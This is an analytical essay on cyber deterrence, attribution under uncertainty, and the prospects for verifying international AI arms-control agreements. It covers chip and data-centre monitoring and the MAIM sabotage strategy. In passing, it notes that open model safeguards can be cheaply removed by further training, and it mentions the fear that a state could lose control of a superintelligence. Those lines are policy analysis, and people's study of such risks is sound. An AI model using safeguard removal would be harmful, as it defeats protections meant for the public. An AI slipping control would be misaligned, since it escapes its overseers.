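When one state becomes more aggressive, another can become harder to deter. In an invented example, two states have equal opportunities to attack. Given the chance, the first attacks with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.1. If the evidence after an attack fits both equally well, the victim should assign an 80% probability to the first and 20% to the second. If the first state's probability of attacking rises to 0.9, those figures become 90% and 10%, so the second state is less likely to be blamed even though its behavior hasn't changed. Suppose each state's chance of facing retaliation equals the probability the victim assigns to it, the penalty is 50, and an attack is worth 8 to the second state. The second state's expected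 punishment falls from 10 to 5, so attacking becomes worthwhile.

Baliga and colleagues conclude that a government which concentrates on its worst enemies encourages everyone else to attack. The same reasoning suggests that if AI enables many more groups to carry out serious attacks, each of the old suspects will look less guilty whenever the evidence is ambiguous, a problem that has little to do with forensics.

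Their most surprising result is that better evidence can lead to more attacks. In their example, the United States sees signs of an attack from North Korean servers three times in four when North Korea attacks, and one time in four when it does not. The United States wants to retaliate only if North Korea is more likely guilty than innocent. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks 25% of the time, and the United States retaliates two-thirds of the time when it sees the signs. US analysts then learn to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, though they find it in only a quarter of attacks. The United States always retaliates when they find the snippet. When the signs appear without it, the United States has more reason than before to suspect a false alarm, and retaliates only a third of the time. North Korea's attack rate rises to 33%.

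This is a special case, because the model assumes that North Korea knows how good American forensics are. Other improvements always help, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks that are easy to attribute. A government can also do better by committing in advance to a policy of retaliation, for instance by delegating the decision to military commanders. This is consistent with Libicki's result, because the government he describes only promises to retaliate and decides again after each attack whether to keep its promise.

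### Does the lack of catastrophic attacks show that deterrence works?

Some scholars doubt that deterrence is the right framework. Thomas Rid, in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), argues that an act of war must be violent, political, and a means of forcing an opponent to do something, and that no known cyberattack had met all three conditions. He classes cyberattacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. Fear of punishment has never stopped governments from spying on each other, so on Rid's view continual intrusions are weak evidence of whether states could deter something worse.

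Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett go further in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). They argue that deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, but rivals who share the same networks are in constant contact and always have something to probe or steal. They recommend continuously disrupting opponents' operations. The United States adopted a version of this in 2018 under the name persistent engagement, which Blagden describes as a continuous cycle of tracking and offensive action. Disruption requires less attribution than punishment because the defender has to find the servers an operation runs on but doesn't have to prove who ordered it. Their case is strong for espionage and theft, but much weaker for attacks that would kill people or shut down a country's power. Those attacks are rare, and deterrence is a plausible explanation for why.

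Such attacks may also be rare because they are difficult and not very useful. Wartime is the best test of this, because an enemy who is already being bombed has less to fear from retaliation. Libicki notes that Serbia in 1999, Iraq in 2003 and al-Qaeda were all fighting the United States and carried out no known cyberattacks on it. They may have lacked the skill, but Russia had it, and Nye still judged its use of cyberattacks in Georgia and Ukraine to have been relatively limited. He also reports that, according to former officials, the United States may have held back from using cyber weapons against Iraqi air defences in 2003 and Libyan ones in 2011 because of the laws of war and doubts about the effects.

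These cases favour limited usefulness as the explanation, though they are few and fairly old. Blagden reasonably warns that successful deterrence leaves little evidence, so any count of attacks will understate its effect. If fear of punishment has prevented catastrophic attacks, it should continue to do so as AI improves, as long as governments can still find the people responsible. But if attackers held back because the weapons were unreliable, better AI could remove the main restraint.

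### Speed, and deterrence from complexity

*The Age of AI* raises the fear that AI-enabled attacks will move so fast that a government has to respond before it knows who is attacking. This fear is reasonable in a nuclear crisis, because a state that waits may lose the missiles it meant to retaliate with, and striking first may destroy some of the enemy's missiles.

Libicki argues that cyberattacks create no such pressure, because retaliation cannot disarm the attacker. Hackers need only a computer and a network connection, and destroying the computer costs them a few hundred dollars. Retaliation is meant to persuade them not to try again, so it can wait until the evidence is better. In his example, a government that has promised to retaliate is 60% sure of its suspect, and otherwise blames a non-state group. Retaliating at once has an expected loss of 2.18, compared with 1.2 for never retaliating.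 Suppose the government first investigates, with a 25% chance of clearing the suspect and a 75% chance of raising its confidence to 80%. The expected loss then falls to 0.93, because the government retaliates only if its confidence rises.

Delay has drawbacks that this figure doesn't include. The government looks weak in the meantime, the attacker may try something bolder, and a late response can seem vindictive. The response may also take longer than expected. Sakellariadis argues in *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* that a policy of punishment requires further analysis after the attacker is identified, which takes more time. These are reasons to investigate quickly, but they don't justify retaliating within minutes.

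Defence does have to happen within minutes. An automated system can block traffic or isolate a server without knowing who is behind the attack. Letting it strike back as well is dangerous. Libicki warned in 2009 that an attacker who expects automatic retaliation can route the attack through an orphanage, a trusted ally, or a computer inside the victim's own network.

AI-enabled attacks could change Libicki's conclusion if they threatened the victim's ability to respond. An attack that disabled nuclear command systems or early-warning radar would give the victim a reason to act while it still could, and a credible fear of such an attack might do the same. Libicki says that after a major cyberattack on military networks, the first priority is to find out whether a physical attack is about to follow. His point about disarming could also fail if a state's best hackers were AI systems running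 in a few large data centres, because an enemy could destroy those centres, whereas a laptop is easy to replace. The pressure to respond early would then come more from the weapons' possible targets and their dependence on data centres than from their speed.

The book also suggests that "deterrence will likely arise from complexity". One reading is that attackers will hold back because they cannot predict what their own weapons will do. Software that adapts as it spreads might damage an ally or the attacker's own systems. Such restraint resembles entanglement and does not require attribution. The American hesitation over Iraq and Libya suggests that these doubts influence planners.

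The other possible meaning is that attackers will not know how, or how fast, an AI-equipped victim might respond. That is a threat of punishment in which C is unknown. A cautious state may assume the worst, but an overconfident one may assume that the response will fail, and the victim cannot correct that assumption without revealing its capabilities. On either reading, complexity mainly restrains governments that have a lot to lose and take time to think about it. It would do little to stop terrorists who want as much damage as possible and do not care where it occurs.

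## Dual use, concealment and limits on AI weapons

According to *The Age of AI*, limits on AI weapons would be hard to verify because a state cannot safely describe its AI weapons, others cannot easily tell them from civilian software, and anyone can hide them.

### The disclosure paradox

Negotiators have to describe a weapon before they can limit it. The United States could tell the Soviet Union how many missiles it had without making them any less dangerous. But *The Age of AI* points out that describing a cyber weapon lets the other side repair the flaw that the weapon exploits, or copy the weapon and use it on someone else.

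The paradox applies only partly to AI models. A model that is good at finding software flaws does not depend on any one of them, so a rival who hears about it has a reason to improve its defences but does not learn which flaws to fix. AI companies publish their models' scores on hacking tests, and the models are no less useful to hackers afterwards. Disclosure would weaken narrower military systems more, because an enemy who knew how a drone recognises tanks could work out how to disguise a tank.

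A bigger worry is that inspectors could steal a trained model, since it is a file of numbers that anyone who can read it can copy. A treaty could still cap the computing power used in training, or require a safety test before release, without anyone handing over the file. After a test, though, it would be difficult to prove to the other side that the model its inspectors tested is the one in use.

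The appendix "The Dim Prospects for Cyber Arms Control" in Libicki's RAND study is as pessimistic as the book, but for other reasons. He argues that a cap on numbers is pointless when anyone can duplicate a weapon instantly. Banning methods of attack would mean banning knowledge, which he compares to making advanced mathematics illegal. A ban on attack code would conflict with its legitimate uses, since defenders need it to build their defences, and with espionage, which no treaty forbids. Inspectors could not find the code anyway, because the world stores too much data, much of it encrypted, and "bad code does not emit telltale odors." The only approach he calls even barely feasible is to ban the writing of attack code and hope that someone on a small team of elite hackers reports the others.

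Most of this also applies to AI software, except the point about numbers. Libicki makes an exception for botnets, networks of hijacked computers, because the damage they do depends on their size. AI resembles a botnet in this respect because a copied model does nothing until it runs on a chip, and a state with a million advanced chips can run far more copies than a state with a thousand. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count.

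### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Nearly every weapon that states have agreed to limit has some civilian counterpart, so dual use alone does not rule out arms control. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that the prospects for arms control depend on two features of a technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily others can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. States need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections when the two are hard to tell apart. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is widely used, an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others.

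Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 weapons technologies on both scales, some for more than one period. The table shows three of their ratings and their forecast for AI.

| | Distinguishability | Integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets since 1970 | High | Low | Agreements with a mix of checks |
| Nuclear technology | Low | Low | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Cyber weapons | Low | High | States considered limits but agreed on none |
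| AI (forecast) | Low | High | Failure expected |

Nuclear technology gets a low rating for distinguishability because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) see a clear line between peaceful and military nuclear work, since power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium, but no such line in AI. The two accounts are compatible if the nuclear line is visible only from inside the plant. Governments let inspectors in because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they mentioned no wider risk to security.

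An inspector of AI systems might learn much more. Vaynman and Volpe expect the difference between military and civilian AI to lie deep in the code, and the same code may run in logistics, intelligence and commercial products. They call this combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control.

Their data support the theory fairly well, strongly so in 23 of 29 episodes by their own count. But only five of those episodes fall in the dead zone. One is motor vehicles, for which they record no agreement but also no sign that anyone considered one. Another is biological weapons, on which states did agree to a treaty, but it had no means of verification.

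A technology's position on these scales can change. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos while the space rockets were still on open pads, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. By contrast, spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons once they could dock with satellites, because a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

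Vaynman and Volpe build on this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware or isolated networks. The missile precedent is only partly encouraging, because the superpowers moved their missiles into silos to protect them, and the visible difference was a side effect. A state that gains from disguising its military AI would need some other reason to keep it recognisable.

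States could also avoid the problem by limiting all very large AI models, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would then have to measure a model's size but not determine its intended use. However, the limit would also restrict models used in medicine, research and business, which makes governments less likely to accept it.

### When inspectors see too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model the choice facing a state that has promised not to arm. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of the deal, G is what the cheat gains from new weapons, and k is what the effort costs. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, a deal can hold only if

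[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The right-hand side, the temptation to cheat, is then 4. If τ is 20%, the left-hand side is 2.8 and the deal fails. If inspections raise τ to 80%, the left-hand side rises to 8.2 and the promise is worth keeping.

But inspections may also show the other side where to strike. If they shift the military balance far enough, the inspecting state does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow it, not because Iraq had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weakness. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships,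 which spies could monitor without inspections.

Inspecting a data centre presents the same problem, because an inspector who confirms how many chips it holds may also learn how it gets its power and cooling, which a saboteur would want to know. Better ways of keeping a model's parameters secret would not remove that risk.

### Training is easier to find than use

*The Age of AI* says of AI weapons that "detecting their presence or verifying their absence is difficult or impossible". It also says that "creating an AI requires the resources of large companies or nation-states". Both statements can be true, because the first is about detecting weapons that may already exist and the second is about creating an AI.

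Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for months. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw roughly 130 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. A site that size is hard to hide from satellites or grid operators. Running a copy of the finished model may take only one server, and small models fit on a laptop or a drone. Inspectors therefore have a reasonable chance of noticing a large training project but very little chance of finding a stolen copy. Klyman and Piliero add that many models one generation behind the best are free to download, and that users can cheaply remove their safeguards with further training.

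Limits on training would do little about drones that use small models or hackers who use existing ones. But they could slow the arrival of more dangerous models and limit how many states have them. Mass use of a model is also easier to detect than use of a single copy, because running a million copies, like training, takes many chips.

A determined state might still build a secret data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether one could work on the seabed and whether heat, sound or images would reveal it. Disguising a data centre as a factory would probably be easier, but the state would have to obtain chips and electricity without anyone noticing.

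### Checking chips and data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to confirm both that a state used its declared computing as it says and that it has no large undeclared computing. The report describes six largely independent ways to check: security features built into chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying. Any one of them, if complete, could in principle be enough, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six.

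Much of the technology does not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until the technology improves substantially. The methods that rely on people are closer to ready. Libicki had little faith in informers, but he was thinking of small groups of hackers, and a large AI project employs many more people who might talk. Baker and colleagues still consider it unclear how well whistleblowing would work, because that depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

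Some simpler measures could come sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that joint monitoring of everything entering and leaving a data centre, modelled on a nuclear treaty, would take less than two years to set up. This would stop a state from secretly removing chips, but it would not show what the chips are doing.

A treaty that allows states to run models but not to train large ones needs a way to distinguish the two. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that run separate copies need to exchange much less. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, therefore suggests restricting the connections between chips. Its other suggestions include capping the chips' operating speed.

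Inspectors could also try to recognise training from outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Power use alone cannot distinguish training from work such as climate simulation, and nobody has published the rate of false alarms for that method. If 10 of 1,000 data centres were training models illegally, a test that was wrong 5% of the time in either direction would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 50 innocent sites. Cheats would presumably also try to disguise training as something else.

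*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors can later compare it with what the operator declared. This avoids having to trust every chip but provides only raw evidence, so inspectors would still have to decide whether the declared work was allowed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track AI chips, leaves out consumer graphics cards and says further research is needed on whether they could also be used for violations.

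Even a good verification system fails if the other side thinks someone has tampered with it. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that states could then give each other full access to see what their chips are doing or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm that they are off. Inspectors can easily check that a chip has no power, but a state that turns off its chips also loses the income from running existing models.

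This research weakens the claim that verification is "impossible", at least for large projects, but it does not yet show that verification works against a government that is trying to cheat. Vaynman and Volpe warn that inspectors would need to see secret algorithms and data. This is true for now, but could change if the confidential methods succeed.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *The Age of AI*, has since proposed a strategy that relies on AI projects being easy to find. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if one state came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project for fear that the state would either dominate them or lose control of it. They expect this threat to deter every state from trying. They call the arrangement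 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

The threat escalates in steps. A state first spies on a rival's project. It may then secretly degrade the training, openly attack the data centre or its power supply with cyber weapons, bomb the site, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to understand these steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. They also want data centres built far from cities.

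Hendrycks and colleagues take a very different position from the book. They compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, and give chips the role that uranium played in nuclear control. They describe a hypothetical American superintelligence project in the desert as "easily observed by satellite". Attribution also matters less, because a state has to find the project it wants to stop but does not have to identify an attacker, and poor attribution helps the state if it sabotages the project.

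That is a problem for MAIM. Training runs often go wrong on their own, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider useful cover for sabotage. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will fix the bug and carry on, without learning that its rivals are determined to stop it. Attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less, as Karl Mueller notes in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and the steps that would reliably stop a project are the most likely to start a war.

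A second objection is that the target may be too large and spread out. Mueller thinks that crippling the American AI industry by physical attack would take far more than a few small strikes. He also advises states to reduce their vulnerabilities, whereas MAIM requires them to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that hardening would not work, because building underground would take three to five times as long, cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff. This reply applies better to a state that buries one giant data centre than to one that spreads its work over many ordinary ones.

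Rivals also have to judge which projects are dangerous, and a data centre that is training a superintelligence may look much like one that serves chatbot users. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine the code on site and report only whether the project breaks the rules. They think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand this access. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests the opposite, because a state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to keep inspectors out. MAIM therefore needs much of the same verification as arms control, under conditions that make states less willing to allow it.

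In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison treat AI as hard to observe, but they also say that only the United States and China had the computing capacity to train the most advanced models, which is a physical constraint. They wanted the two countries to start talks while this lasted, with an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants to follow eventually. Vaynman and Volpe consider that model fundamentally flawed for AI, because AI inspections would expose far more of a country's other secrets than nuclear inspections do.

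### Rules on conduct

States can also restrict how they use a technology without limiting who has it. Vaynman and Volpe recommend this for technologies in the dead zone. It avoids most of the problems of inspection, but the victim learns of a violation only after the damage and then has to establish who was responsible. Rules on use therefore depend on attribution instead of verification, and investigators have had more success with attribution.

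Klyman and Piliero give several precedents. A US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea restricted dangerous manoeuvres by warships, so it did not become outdated as the ships changed. The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for their companies' activities in space, an approach that would suit an industry led by private firms.

The closest precedent is the pledge that Presidents Obama and Xi made in September 2015 not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. It did not cover ordinary spying. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported that successful break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen from dozens a month in 2013 to fewer than ten. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the military and American pressure, including the 2014 indictment of the five army hackers. Some of the fall may reflect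 hackers getting better at avoiding detection. The pledge may have reinforced a change already under way, but in late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits.

Wider rules have been weaker still. A UN expert group agreed in 2015 on voluntary norms for cyberspace, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, points out that the UN's work on cyber threats has produced no binding treaty and no means of enforcement, and expects the same outcome for advanced AI. Libicki thought norms could still do some good if governments also promised to help investigate attacks traced to their own territory. Such a promise would not stop a state willing to be caught, but it might discourage states from hiring or tolerating criminals.

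Autonomous weapons could make rules on conduct harder to enforce. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, warns that as these weapons spread, a government may be unable to tell who sent the machine that killed one of its leaders. A drone that needs no radio link leaves investigators no signal to trace, and if many groups can buy the same model, investigators can learn little from the wreckage about who used it. In December 2021, after eight years of UN talks on these weapons, governments agreed only to ten more days of discussion. In 2023 they gave negotiators until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement, but the negotiators must work by consensus, so a single country can block the result.

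The United States and China have made one relevant commitment. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two presidents had met in November 2023, as Kissinger and Allison had urged, and their officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva the following May. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems to confirm compliance, and the first evidence of a violation could be a nuclear launch.
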